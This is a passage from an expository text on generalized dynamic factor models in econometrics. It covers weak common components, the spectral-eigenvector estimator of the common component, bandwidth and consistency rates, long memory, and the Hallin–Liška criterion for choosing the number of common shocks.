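with each dᵢ strictly between −1 and 1. If all the dᵢ are equal, every common component is a multiple of the same variable and r = 1, however persistent that variable is. If the dᵢ differ, no common component is a weighted sum of the others. For such a sum to reproduce one of them, the weights would have to match the response to a shock at every lag, and a finite number of geometric sequences with different rates of decay can't cancel each other at every lag. Each new value of d therefore adds a dimension, and infinitely many values leave no finite set of static factors. Truncating the filters at some lag gives only an approximation.

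Philipp Gersing, Matteo Barigozzi, Christoph Rust and Manfred Deistler discuss two versions of this case, both with q = 1, in the 2026 version of *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*. In the first, each value of d occurs in infinitely many series. Averaging the series that share a value then recovers a separate factor for each value, so there are infinitely many pervasive static factors and the usual static model does not apply. In the second, the immediate response to the shock is pervasive, but the squared coefficients on the later, slowly fading responses have a finite sum. That panel has one pervasive static factor and infinitely many that are not pervasive.

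### The canonical decomposition

Gersing and his co-authors use these cases to connect the static and dynamic models. They split each series into three parts:

xᵢₜ = Cᵢₜ + wᵢₜ + ξᵢₜ, where χᵢₜ = Cᵢₜ + wᵢₜ.

C is the static common component, the part that principal components estimate. They call w the weak common component.

The common component χ is the projection of a series x on everything that survives averaging over series and dates, while C is the projection of x on what survives averaging over series at date t alone. An average at a single date is also an average over series and dates, with zero weight on all other dates, so the variables behind C are a subset of those behind χ. The idiosyncratic component ξ is uncorrelated with all the variables behind χ, so projecting either x or χ on the smaller set gives C. The remainder, w = χ − C, is uncorrelated with C at the same date and with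 ξ at every date. The split is unique because each projection is unique.

The weak component is common in the dynamic sense, but it disappears from every average taken at a single date. The static model therefore puts it in the idiosyncratic component, which equals w + ξ. The static common component C and the weak component w can be correlated at different dates. For example, when only series 1 lags, its weak component is uₜ₋₁, which was the static common component of the other series a month earlier. Many static models assume that the common and idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags. Except in special cases, this assumption rules out a weak component.

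Barigozzi and Hallin stress that these weak factors differ from factors with loadings such as 1/√i, whose sum of squares grows slowly but without limit. A factor of the second kind belongs to C if the series load it at a single date, whereas w typically consists of leads or lags of common shocks that matter for only a few series. Gersing and his co-authors expect a component like w in nearly every large panel, because it would be surprising if a shock's effects were as widespread after many months as they were at first.

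Using more principal components does not recover w, because they do not estimate a factor consistently if its eigenvalue stays bounded, as Alexei Onatski showed in 2012. Adding more series does not help either, for the same reason it did not help in the earlier example of a shock that reached only ten series. Using data from other dates does help, since the weak factor may be the lag of a shock that was visible in the other series a month earlier.

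A simulation in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* illustrates this. A variable f with variance 1 follows fₜ = 0.8fₜ₋₁ plus a shock. The first ten series load fₜ₋₁, and the others load only fₜ, with loadings that differ from series to series. For series 1 the decomposition is

C₁ₜ = 0.8fₜ and w₁ₜ = fₜ₋₁ − 0.8fₜ,

with variances 0.64 and 0.36. Even a perfect estimate of C therefore misses χ₁ by a mean squared error of 0.36. In 500 simulated panels, the estimates based on one, two, three, five or nine principal components failed to converge as n and T grew. The two-sided estimate from dynamic principal components had a mean squared error of 0.32 with 30 series and 60 observations, and 0.07 with 240 series and 480 observations.

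The weak component can even be the entire common component. Suppose each series responds to the shock one month later than the series before it, so that χᵢₜ = uₜ₋ᵢ₊₁. The common components are uncorrelated with each other within any month, so there are no static factors and C = 0. But next month's common component of series 50 equals this month's common component of series 49, and both are a shock that has already passed through 49 series. If each series has unrelated noise of variance 1, combining those 49 observations predicts the common component of series 50 with an error variance of 1/50. No real panel is lined up this neatly, but the example shows that a panel can have q = 1 and r = 0, although applied work usually assumes that r ≥ q.

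### How large the weak component is

In *A Distributed Lag Approach to the Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, Gersing (2026) measured the weak component in three panels of European data from 2000 to 2025. The method regresses each series on the estimated static factors and their lags, and choosing no lags for a series sets its weak component to zero.

| Panel | Series | Observations | Static common share of variance | Weak common share of variance |
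|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area and member countries, monthly | 381 | 309 | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Euro area and member countries, quarterly | 595 | 103 | 38.9% | 0.3% |

In the monthly panel, the selection criterion led to at least one lag for 130 of the 381 series. The weak component's average variance share of 3.6% therefore combines an average of roughly 10% for those series with zeros for the other 251. The share exceeded 10% for 55 series and reached 25.5% for the euro area's Economic Sentiment Indicator. That indicator swung widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, but its static common component hardly moved. Adding the weak component brought the estimate much closer to the data.

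The quarterly share is close to zero. A delay of a month or two partly disappears in quarterly data, and with only 103 observations the criterion requires stronger evidence to add a lag. In the third panel, only one of the 63 quarterly German series, the investment share of non-financial corporations, received any lags. Its weak component was large, accounting for 40% of its variance, compared with 30% for its static common component.

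The estimates for the United States are larger. *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* uses 123 monthly series from 1959 to 2025, with four common shocks and eight static factors. The weak share exceeded 5% for 94 of the series. It was 10.7% for the unemployment rate, 10.8% for consumer price inflation and 32.9% for hourly earnings in goods production, but only about 1% for industrial production. The low figure for industrial production makes sense, since weak components tend to cancel in an aggregate of many industries.

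Using too few static factors could explain some of the US share, but 68 series still had a weak share above 5% with twelve factors instead of eight. A more serious concern is that the estimated share can't be negative, so estimation error can make it positive even for a series with no weak component. The European method is less prone to this because it can return exactly zero, as it did for most series. I therefore think the European figures are the better guide to how widespread weak components are, though they may miss small ones.

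### The case for a finite static form

Gersing accepts the canonical decomposition but argues that a finite set of static factors is good enough if the forecaster also uses their lags. The static factors are filtered common shocks. If the shocks can be recovered from the factors' present and past values, every common component, including its weak part, is a filter of the static factors, and a finite number of lags should approximate it well. Gersing also bases an estimator on this approximation.

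Recovering the shocks in this way can fail when r = q. Suppose series 1 loads uₜ and every other series loads uₜ − 3uₜ₋₁, which is then the only pervasive static factor. Its present and past values account for one ninth of the variance of uₜ, and the missing information is in its future values, which a forecaster does not have. The failure disappears if enough series load uₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ instead, because there are then two pervasive static factors, and three times the second minus twice the first equals uₜ. When r exceeds q, recovery works for almost all parameter values. Empirical studies usually find more static factors than shocks, as in the US panel, which has eight static factors and four shocks, so Gersing regards the failure as a special case.

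Even when the number of static factors is infinite, a few of them can explain most of the common variance. In the panel with χᵢₜ = cᵢuₜ/(1 − dᵢL), suppose the forecaster knows only three static factors, the common components of series with d equal to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.85. For a series with some other d, the share of the common variance left unexplained is the product of ((d − dⱼ)/(1 − d dⱼ))² over these three values dⱼ. This share is at most 1.4% for any d from 0 to 0.9 but 49% for d = 0.98, so the approximation works well unless the effects of shocks fade very slowly.

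The static approach works poorly when the panel has few static factors. In daily volatilities of 78 bank stocks from 2014 to 2023, Gersing et al. find one common shock and one static factor (r = 1). Every bank's static common component is then a multiple of the same variable, so a market-wide shock must fade at the same rate for every bank. In the dynamic estimates, banks' responses to the shock differ clearly, both at first and over longer horizons.

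Barigozzi and Hallin offer a different reason not to worry about factors that are hard to detect. A missed factor ends up in the idiosyncratic component. A forecaster who also predicts that component ignores only its correlations with other series, which must be small or the factor would have been easy to find. This reasoning applies best to factors with small loadings on every series and is less convincing for a lag that dominates a few series. When only series 1 lags, its idiosyncratic component in the static model is white noise, so its own past is useless for forecasting, even though the panel could predict half its variance.

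Despite this, Barigozzi and Hallin prefer the dynamic model, and they prove that it forecasts at least as well when the components are known. They compare a forecast that uses the past of all dynamic common components and of the target's own ξ with one that uses the past of all static common components and of the target's own w + ξ. The first set of information determines the second, so the first forecast has a mean squared error that is no larger. The dynamic model's two parts are also easier to combine. Since χ and ξ are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, the sum of their separate forecasts is the best linear forecast from this information. The same is not true of C and w + ξ, which can be correlated across dates.

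Barigozzi and Hallin state the ranking for the squared error at every date, but their argument establishes it only on average, since a forecaster with less information can still be lucky in a given month. More importantly, forecasters have to estimate the components in practice. The dynamic model requires estimating a spectral density matrix for hundreds of series from a few hundred observations, whereas the static model requires only a covariance matrix. If the weak component is as small as in the quarterly European panel, the extra estimation error could easily outweigh the dynamic model's advantage.

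## Estimating the common component from spectral eigenvectors

The representation theorem recovers the common component χ by projecting each series on the first q dynamic principal components of a growing panel, assuming the panel's spectral density matrix is known. The estimator that Forni and colleagues proposed in 2000 makes the same projection using an estimate of that matrix. It requires the number of common shocks, q, which the next section explains how to choose.

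### The algorithm

Forni and colleagues describe the computation in an appendix to *Reference Cycles*. Including the preparation of the data, it has six steps.

1. Make each series stationary, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation.

2. Choose a bandwidth M and compute the sample autocovariance matrices up to lag M. Γ̂ₖ is the sum of xₜxₜ₋ₖ′ over the available dates, divided by T − k, and Γ̂₋ₖ = Γ̂ₖ′.

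3. Combine them into an estimate of the spectral density matrix,
 Σ̂(θ) = (1/2π) × the sum over k from −M to M of wₖ Γ̂ₖ exp(−ikθ), with weights wₖ = 1 − |k|/(M + 1),
 at the 2M + 1 frequencies θₛ = 2πs/(2M + 1), where s runs from 0 to 2M.

4. At each frequency, find the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Write them as row vectors p₁(θ), p₂(θ) and so on, each of length one, and form the n by n matrix
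 K(θ) = p₁(θ)\*p₁(θ) + … + p_q(θ)\*p_q(θ),
 where the asterisk means transposing the vector and taking complex conjugates.

5. Turn K(θ) into filter weights by the inverse Fourier transform,
 Kₖ = 1/(2M + 1) × the sum over s of K(θₛ) exp(ikθₛ), for k from −M to M.

6. Apply the filter to the data,
 χ̂ₜ = the sum over k from −M to M of Kₖxₜ₋ₖ.

The first step, standardization, keeps noisy series from dominating the principal components. If we add an unrelated white-noise series with variance 25 to the last section's two-group panel of 20 series, its eigenvalue is 25/2π and the common shock's is 21/2π, so the first dynamic principal component would be the unrelated series. After standardization, the eigenvalues are 1/2π for the unrelated series and 10.5/2π for the common shock.

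The weights wₖ in the third step, called the Bartlett window, fall linearly from 1 at lag zero towards 0 at lag M + 1. They limit the influence of the autocovariances at long lags. If every sample autocovariance had full weight, the estimate would jump erratically from one frequency to the next, however long the sample.

Steps four to six carry out the projection. Filtering the panel with pⱼ gives the j-th dynamic principal component. Its spectral density is the eigenvalue λⱼ(θ), and its cross-spectral density with the panel is Σ(θ)pⱼ(θ)\* = λⱼ(θ)pⱼ(θ)\*. The projection divides covariance by variance at each frequency, so λⱼ(θ) cancels and the projection weights are pⱼ(θ)\*. The components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, so their contributions add up to K(θ).

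An eigenvector remains an eigenvector when we multiply it by any complex number of absolute value 1, and software may return a different multiple at each frequency. The dynamic principal components, like the common shocks, are therefore not unique. K(θ) and the estimate of χ are unaffected because the factors multiplying pⱼ and pⱼ\* cancel.

The method never inverts an n by n matrix, so it works even when there are more series than observations. For the euro-area panel of 447 series and 120 months, a bandwidth of M = 3 gives seven frequencies. The eigenvectors at −θ are the complex conjugates of those at θ, so they need to be computed at only four of the seven. With M = 0 there is only one frequency, and the method reduces to ordinary principal components.

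### Brillinger's optimality property

David Brillinger introduced dynamic principal components and discusses them at length in his book *Time Series: Data Analysis and Theory*. Suppose we want to summarize n series by q filtered series, then reconstruct each of the n from the past, present and future values of the q. Brillinger showed that using the first q dynamic principal components as the summaries minimizes the total variance of the reconstruction errors.

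Filters act on each frequency separately, so the best reconstruction of the series from q components can be found one frequency at a time. At each frequency, the reconstruction's spectral density matrix has rank at most q, and the q leading eigenvectors give the best approximation of that rank. The same argument, applied to the covariance matrix, shows that ordinary principal components are optimal among summaries that use a single date. The variance left over at frequency θ is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, so the total variance the q components explain is the integral of λ₁(θ) + … + λ_q(θ) over all frequencies.

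Constant weights are a special case of filters, so q dynamic components explain at least as much variance as q ordinary ones. For the shock and its delayed copy, uₜ and uₜ₋₁, one ordinary component explains half the total variance, while one dynamic component explains all of it.

Brillinger's result is about reconstructing the observed series x, but a forecaster wants the common component χ. These goals differ in a finite panel because the components are chosen to explain the variance of x, which includes idiosyncratic noise, so some of that noise ends up in the estimate of χ. The noise averages out as the number of series n grows, so a method for compressing data can also be used to estimate a factor model.

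### Covariances of the two parts

The eigenvectors also split the spectral density matrix itself:

Σ̂χ(θ) = λ₁(θ)p₁(θ)\*p₁(θ) + … + λ_q(θ)p_q(θ)\*p_q(θ),

and Σ̂ξ(θ) is the corresponding sum over the other n − q eigenvectors. Integrating exp(ikθ)Σ̂χ(θ) over all frequencies gives an estimate of the covariance matrix of the common components at lag k, and the same operation on Σ̂ξ(θ) gives that of the idiosyncratic components. In practice a sum over the frequency grid replaces the integral.

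These matrices contain the covariances of the common components with their own past that a linear forecast needs. They are averages over the whole sample, so computing them does not require observations from after the sample ends. The one-sided forecast of 2005 therefore starts from them.

At lag k, the estimated autocovariance matrices of the common and idiosyncratic components add up to wₖΓ̂ₖ, where wₖ is the window weight, instead of the sample autocovariance matrix Γ̂ₖ. With a bandwidth of M = 3, they add up to only three quarters of the sample autocovariance at lag 1, and to zero at any lag beyond 3. A forecaster who wants to use them twelve months ahead therefore needs a bandwidth well above 12.

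### The two-group panel with twenty series

The two-group panel shows what the dynamic method gains. Let ten series load uₜ and ten load uₜ₋₁, with noise of variance 1, and suppose the sample is so long that we know the spectral density matrix exactly. At every frequency its largest eigenvalue is (n + 1)/2π = 21/2π and the other nineteen equal 1/2π. The leading eigenvector is

p(θ) = (1, …, 1, exp(iθ), …, exp(iθ))/√20,

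with ten entries of each kind. The factor exp(iθ) moves a series forward by a month, so the dynamic principal component adds the leading series at time t to the lagging series at time t + 1. All twenty then contain the same shock uₜ. For each leading series, the projection gives

χ̂ᵢₜ = the average of the ten leading series at t and the ten lagging series at t + 1,

which equals uₜ plus noise of variance 1/20. For the lagging series, the conjugate factor exp(−iθ) restores the delay. Their estimate is the same average one month earlier, uₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance 1/20.

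The two ordinary principal components each average the ten series of one group at a single date, which leaves noise of variance 1/10.

The errors in the estimated covariances differ by the same factor of two. The true covariance between the common components of two series in the same group is 1. Forni and colleagues show that the dynamic method gives 1 + 1/n, while ordinary principal components give 1 + 2/n. With n = 20, the estimates are 1.05 and 1.10, which are 5% and 10% too high. In each case, the excess is the noise variance that remains in the average.

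Any variance the estimate adds to the common component is taken from the idiosyncratic component. The ten idiosyncratic components in a group are uncorrelated, and their sum has variance 10. Ordinary principal components give each an estimated variance of 0.9 and each pair a covariance of −0.1, so the estimated variance of the sum is zero. The estimated covariance matrix is therefore singular, as it always is with this method. The dynamic estimate gives the sum a variance of 5, half the true value, but its covariance matrix is invertible, which matters for a forecasting method that weights series by their idiosyncratic variance.

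Forni and colleagues also tried unequal loadings in a panel of 20 series. In each group, half the series had a loading of 0.6, and the other half had a loading that they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. They added enough noise to give every series a variance of 1. The total error variance of the dynamic estimate stayed at about half that of the static one across the whole range of loadings.

The same alignment helps when only some of the series are of interest. In *Reference Cycles*, Forni and colleagues consider a shock that reaches leading series at once, coincident series after one period and lagging series after two. The traditional coincident index averages only the coincident series. With twenty series of each kind and noise of variance 1 in each series, this leaves noise of variance 1/20 in the index. The dynamic method uses all sixty series and reduces the variance to 1/60.

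### Two-sided filters and the end of the sample

The estimate of uₜ in the two-group panel uses next month's values of the ten lagging series. A series that responds late contains information about a shock only after it has occurred, so a method that uses all the available information must use future values as well as past ones.

The filters are usually two-sided even when every series responds to a shock immediately. Suppose the common component is uₜ for half the series and uₜ + 0.8uₜ₋₁ + 0.64uₜ₋₂ + … for the other half, again with equal white noise. The second half still reflects this month's shock in later months. The filter weights shrink by about two thirds with each month of distance, in both directions, and never reach zero.

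The matrix of filters can be one-sided for every series only if it uses no lags. K(θ) equals its own conjugate transpose, so K₋ₖ = Kₖ′. The weight on next month's value of series j in the estimate for series i therefore equals the weight on last month's value of series i in the estimate for series j. If all weights on future values were zero, all weights on past values would be too.

Using later observations causes no problem in the middle of the sample. At date T, the last month, there are none, and the simplest response is to drop the missing terms. In the two-group panel, the estimate for a leading series then becomes one twentieth of the sum of the ten leading series, which is uₜ/2 plus noise of variance 1/40. The estimate's mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/40 = 0.275, compared with 0.05 earlier in the sample.

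Adding more series does not solve the problem, because the estimate still converges to half the shock and the mean squared error to 0.25, even though the noise vanishes as n grows. A plain average of the ten leading series would have a mean squared error of 0.1, and this error would fall to zero as n grows. So the panel contains enough information about the latest shock, but the truncated filter uses the wrong weights.

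Filling in the missing month with each series' own forecast doesn't help here either. Every series in this panel is white noise, so its forecast is zero, and filling in the forecast is the same as dropping the term. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one works in this example because there is a single shock and every loading is 1. With several shocks and different loadings, no single rescaling is right for all series, and one has to calculate new weights for the available data.

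The filter uses data from M periods in each direction. When Forni and colleagues built their European index, they therefore regarded the estimates for the first and last M quarters as bad and replaced them with the observed series. This is reasonable for an index, because averaging over many series removes most of the noise, but it works poorly for a single series. In the two-group panel, the substitution gives an error variance of 1 for each series, though averaging the ten leading series reduces this to 0.1.

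Forecasting has the same problem. Next month's common component of a lagging series is also uₜ, so the truncated filter again recovers only half the shock, with an error of 0.275. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2011), in *One-Sided Representations of Generalized Dynamic Factor Models*, concluded that filters of this kind perform poorly at the end of the sample and can hardly be used for prediction. Researchers can still use the original method to estimate the common component's past values or its covariances.

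### The bandwidth

In the 2000 estimator, the bandwidth M determines both how many autocovariances enter the spectral density and how far the filters reach. A small M leaves out some of the leads and lags that the method is meant to use, and a large M increases sampling error. The table shows both effects. Its middle columns are for the two-group panel with n = 20 and exact autocovariances, so any error comes from the window or the finite number of series. The last column gives the typical error, averaged over frequencies, in the estimated spectral density of one standardized white-noise series with 120 observations.

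| Bandwidth M | Weight on one-month covariances | Two largest eigenvalues, times 2π | Estimated common variance (true value 1) | Sampling error with T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.0 and 6.0 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 18.5 and 3.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 20.1 and 1.9 | 1.00 | 23% |
| no limit | 1 | 21.0 and 1.0 | 1.05 | – |

With a small bandwidth, the link between the two groups looks weaker than it is. The leading eigenvector is still correct in this example, so the filters are too, but the estimated common variance is too low. Part of the common variance moves to the second eigenvalue, which may then look like evidence of a second shock. The nearly perfect figure for M = 10 is a coincidence, because the downward bias from the window cancels the upward bias from having only 20 series.

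Consistency requires M to go to infinity while M/T goes to zero, which hardly narrows the choice of M for a given sample. In *Reference Cycles*, Forni and colleagues recommend a quarter of the square root of T, rounded, because this rule had performed well for simple moving-average and autoregressive models in the 2000 article's simulations. For 120 months, it gives M = 3. Their later forecasting simulations used the whole square root, which gives M = 10.

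They also departed from the rule in their own application, using M = 3 instead of the M = 2 it gives for 50 quarters, because some series clearly led or lagged others. They thought a rule that adapts to the data would be better in principle, but they did not have one. Because the estimates in the table vary so much with M, it is worth checking whether an empirical result holds at other bandwidths.

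### Consistency and rates

The main theoretical result of "The Generalized Dynamic-Factor Model: Identification and Estimation" (2000) is that, for any given series, the estimated common component converges in probability to the true one, χ, as the number of series n and the sample length T both go to infinity. For fixed n, the estimated filters approach the true ones as T grows. As n grows, the projection on the true dynamic principal components converges to χ, as in the representation theorem. A larger panel also has more filters to estimate, so T has to grow fast enough relative to n.

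The first part needs a consistent estimate of the spectral density. Barigozzi and Hallin (2019), in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities*, list standard conditions for this. The effects of a shock must fade fast enough that their sizes, each multiplied by its lag, have a finite sum, and the shocks must satisfy conditions on their fourth moments. Effects that decline geometrically meet the first condition.

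In 2004, Forni and colleagues found that consistency requires T to be at least of the same order as n. At the best possible rate, errors shrink like 1/√n, but reaching that rate requires T of order n². For the 126 monthly series of FRED-MD, n² is 15,876 months, or more than 1,300 years. These results describe growth rates and leave the constants unspecified, so they don't imply that estimates from 65 years of data are bad. They do suggest that sample length will often limit accuracy more than the number of series.

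The requirement on the sample length T is weaker if the estimate only has to consist of common shocks, even with the wrong weights. Forni and colleagues showed that the estimate meets this weaker goal however slowly T grows, and that T of order n, the number of series, is enough for the best rate of convergence. Even imprecise weights average out the idiosyncratic noise if they are spread over many series, but getting the right combination of current and past shocks for a particular series requires a long sample.

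Wen and Hurvich (2026), in *Long Memory in Intrinsically Dynamic Factor Models*, argue that the 2004 rates are incomplete because they leave out the error from cutting off the filters at lag M. This error exists even in the middle of the sample, since the true filters usually have infinitely many weights. Wen and Hurvich add it to the analysis and let the degree of smoothing and the length of the filters differ. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the error in the standard case is the largest of three terms:

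1/√n, √n × M/√T, and √n/M.

The first term is the noise that remains with n series, the second comes from estimating the filter weights, and the third comes from the weights beyond lag M. Longer filters reduce the third term but increase the second. The best compromise is M of order T¹ᐟ⁴, which makes these two terms equal to √n/T¹ᐟ⁴. They go to zero only if T grows faster than n², and they fall to 1/√n only when T reaches order n⁴.

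In the 2004 result, T of order n² was enough for the best rate, but under the new upper bound it isn't quite enough for consistency. The true error may be smaller than this bound. Wen and Hurvich's simulations did not settle whether the second term has to increase with M. *Consistency of Generalized Dynamic Principal Components in Dynamic Factor Models* (2017) studies a different definition of dynamic principal components and proves convergence to the common component however n and T grow, at a rate no slower than the smaller of T¹ᐟ⁴ and n¹ᐟ⁴.

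The two-sided estimator performs better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Forni and colleagues called their original small-sample results encouraging. In the simulations of Gersing and his co-authors, the estimator's error also fell sharply as the panel grew, although T was only twice n, far less than n².

### Long memory

The standard theory assumes that the effects of shocks fade quickly, but some economic and financial series have long memory. Their autocovariances decline as a power of the lag, too slowly to have a finite sum. A common model applies the filter (1 − L)⁻ᵟ to white noise, with the memory parameter δ between 0 and 1/2. With δ = 0.4, about 10% of the initial effect of a shock remains after twelve months and 2.5% after ten years. In an autoregression with coefficient 0.8, about 7% remains after twelve months and practically nothing after ten years.

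In the frequency domain, long memory means that the spectral density diverges like |θ|⁻²ᵟ as the frequency θ approaches zero. An estimator that smooths over neighbouring frequencies is therefore biased near frequency zero. The error from truncating the filters is also harder to control, because the eigenvectors may no longer be smooth enough to guarantee that the filter weights decay quickly.

Wen and Hurvich prove that the two-sided estimator of 2000 can still be consistent. One reason is that the estimator uses the spectral density matrix only through its leading eigenvectors. Multiplying the matrix by a large number at some frequency leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, and K(θ) stays bounded however large the matrix becomes. Long memory in the common components also makes the common eigenvalues larger near frequency zero, which widens the gap between them and the idiosyncratic eigenvalues.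 The leading eigenvectors therefore become easier to estimate where the matrix itself is hardest to estimate. The other reason is that the filter weights are integrals over frequency, so the proof only requires the estimated spectral density to be accurate on average over frequencies, even if it is wrong at frequency zero.

If all common components have the same δ, consistency again requires T to grow faster than n². The requirement is stricter if δ differs between series. When the largest value is 0.25 and the smallest 0.20, T has to grow faster than n⁸, and the theorem does not apply when memory is long and varies too much. Wen and Hurvich consider these conditions conservative. In one calculation, where one series had δ = 0.25 and all others 0.35, the filter weights at lag k declined roughly as 1/k¹·¹, faster than the 1/k⁰·⁸ in their bound.

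Variation in δ rules out a finite set of static factors, just as variation in the rate of geometric decay did in the last section. Earlier work on long memory in factor models assumed static factors and the same memory for every series. To compare the methods, Wen and Hurvich simulated panels with one common shock, δ = 0.4, and an additional geometric response that differed across series. The table gives the total squared error of the estimated common components divided by their total sum of squares.

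| Series n | Observations T | Ordinary principal components | Dynamic principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 800 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The dynamic estimates improve greatly with more observations, but adding series does not improve them. With T = 20, going from 20 to 200 series doubles the error. This fits the theory, in which the number of observations has to grow faster than the number of series. It also suggests that the main source of error in these panels is estimating the spectral density rather than averaging out the noise.

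The results for ordinary principal components are harder to interpret because they depend on how many components one uses. In the last section, three static factors came close to reproducing a panel with infinitely many rates of decay, so a few more components might have reduced these errors considerably. The comparison shows that ordinary principal components can fail badly in such a panel, but it probably overstates their disadvantage when a forecaster chooses the number of components carefully.

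The long-memory result allows long memory only in the common components. If an idiosyncratic component had long memory too, its spectral density would be unbounded near frequency zero, which would violate the eigenvalue condition that defines idiosyncratic components. The consistency theorem also covers only dates at least a fixed fraction of the sample away from both ends, so it excludes the most recent months, which matter most for forecasting.

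## Choosing the number of common shocks

The two-sided estimator uses the q leading eigenvectors at each frequency, so the user must choose q first. If q is too small, the estimate leaves out the effects of at least one common shock, and more data won't correct this. With two unrelated shocks of equal strength, for example, choosing q = 1 loses half the common variance on average.

If q is too large, the additional eigenvectors bring idiosyncratic noise into the estimate. In the two-group panel of 20 series, the average error variance rises from 0.05 with q = 1 to 0.10 with q = 2. An unnecessary component does less harm on average in a larger panel, because the total noise it adds stays bounded as n grows. But the noise can be concentrated in a few series. Suppose two series have idiosyncratic components with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and those of all other series are unrelated. In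 a large panel, the unnecessary component is then close to the average of these two series, and the estimated common component includes about 90% of their idiosyncratic variance. Including one shock too many is therefore usually a smaller mistake than including one too few, though not for every series.

### The Hallin and Liška criterion

The standard method comes from Hallin and Liška (2007), in *Determining the Number of Factors in the General Dynamic Factor Model*. Let λ̄ⱼ be the j-th estimated dynamic eigenvalue, averaged over frequencies. The method chooses the k, between 0 and some maximum, that minimizes

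IC(k) = (λ̄ₖ₊₁ + … + λ̄ₙ)/n + k × c × p(n, T).

The first term measures the variance that k shocks leave unexplained, and it falls with every shock added. The second term is a penalty that rises with k. Here p is a function of the panel's dimensions and c is a positive constant. Another version of the criterion takes the logarithm of the first term and tends to work better in small samples.

Adding the k-th shock lowers the first term by λ̄ₖ/n and raises the penalty by c × p. As Hallin points out, the criterion therefore keeps a shock if λ̄ₖ/n is above the threshold c × p. For a common shock, λ̄ₖ/n settles at a positive level as n grows, so a threshold that tends to zero will eventually fall below it. For an idiosyncratic eigenvalue, λ̄ₖ/n shrinks like 1/n, so the threshold must shrink more slowly than 1/n. It must also shrink more slowly than the estimation error in λ̄ₖ/n, whose order is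 the larger of 1/M² and √(M/T), where M is the bandwidth.

Under these conditions the method finds the true q with probability approaching one as n and T grow. The proof assumes that the q large eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, which rules out weak factors, such as one whose loading on series i is 1/√i. It also assumes that the spectral densities are equally smooth for all series and that the fourth moments of the series are limited.

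The theorem does not help with choosing c. If one value of c gives a consistent method, so does any other, yet varying c in a given panel can produce any estimate from zero to the maximum. Hallin and Liška solve this by applying the criterion to subpanels of increasing size and looking for values of c that give the same number of shocks in all of them.

### A worked example

The eigenvalues in this table are invented. They describe a standardized panel with two common shocks, and each entry is an eigenvalue's share of the total variance. The subpanels have 50 and 100 series, and the full panel has 200.

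| Dynamic eigenvalue | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Second | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Third | 8.0% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Fourth | 6.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Fifth | 5.2% | 3.0% | 1.7% |

For simplicity, suppose we know the spectral density exactly, use the penalty p = 1/√n, and allow at most five shocks. The chosen q is then the number of shares above c/√n.

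| c | Threshold for n = 50, 100, 200 | Chosen q for n = 50, 100, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8%, 2.0%, 1.4% | 5, 5, 5 |
| 0.4 | 5.7%, 4.0%, 2.8% | 4, 3, 2 |
| 0.7 | 9.9%, 7.0%, 4.9% | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.0 | 14.1%, 10.0%, 7.1% | 1, 2, 2 |
| 1.9 | 26.9%, 19.0%, 13.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| 5.0 | 70.7%, 50.0%, 35.4% | 0, 0, 0 |

The selected number of shocks is stable over four ranges of c. For c below 0.24, the penalty is so weak that the method always selects the maximum. It selects 2 for c between 0.57 and 0.85, 1 for c between 1.70 and 2.12, and 0 for c above 4.24. The rule is to ignore the first range and use the second, which here gives the correct q = 2.

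This works because estimates that are too high tend to be unstable. The shares of the idiosyncratic eigenvalues fall faster than the threshold as series are added, so a value of c that includes the third eigenvalue at n = 50 excludes it at n = 200. Estimates that are too low can be stable, since a wide gap between two common shocks has the same effect as the gap between common and idiosyncratic ones. The correct estimate is therefore the stable one with the smallest c, ignoring values of c so small that the penalty hardly matters.

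Hallin and Liška show the same pattern in a simulated panel with 200 series, 200 observations and three common shocks. The estimated number of shocks was stable at 19 (the maximum) for c between 0 and 0.02, at 3 between 0.20 and 0.29, at 2 between 0.36 and 0.48, and at 1 between 0.54 and 0.70. They recommend first putting the series in random order, because many panels list related series together. If T is small, one can vary only n.

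Their simulations covered panels from 70 series and 60 observations to 150 series and 120 observations, with one to three shocks and 500 panels per design. They describe the results as uniformly very good, though the number of shocks was harder to determine when there were three. The conditions were favourable because common shocks explained half the variance of every series and the idiosyncratic components of neighbouring series had a correlation of only about 0.1.

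Real panels can be less informative. The 2005 version of the paper applied the logarithmic criterion to 62 quarterly euro-area series with 40 observations each, and the criterion selected one shock, with c between 0.44 and 0.63. With the paper's penalty function, even at c = 0.44, the criterion would count a second shock only if it removed about 20% of the variance that the first had left unexplained. The result is therefore weak evidence against a smaller second shock.

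### Minimum shares, tests and ratios

Before this criterion existed, users often kept a shock only if it explained some minimum share of the panel's variance, such as 5%. This threshold does not change with n. In the invented panel, a 5% rule gives five shocks with 50 series but two with 100 or 200. The rule also misses a common shock that explains 3% of the variance, however large the panel. It does make clear how large a shock must be to count. Another informal option is to look at a plot of the eigenvalues, which Hallin calls "not that bad".

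Alexei Onatski's 2009 test looks at gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues at a chosen frequency, it uses the ratio

(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ₊₂).

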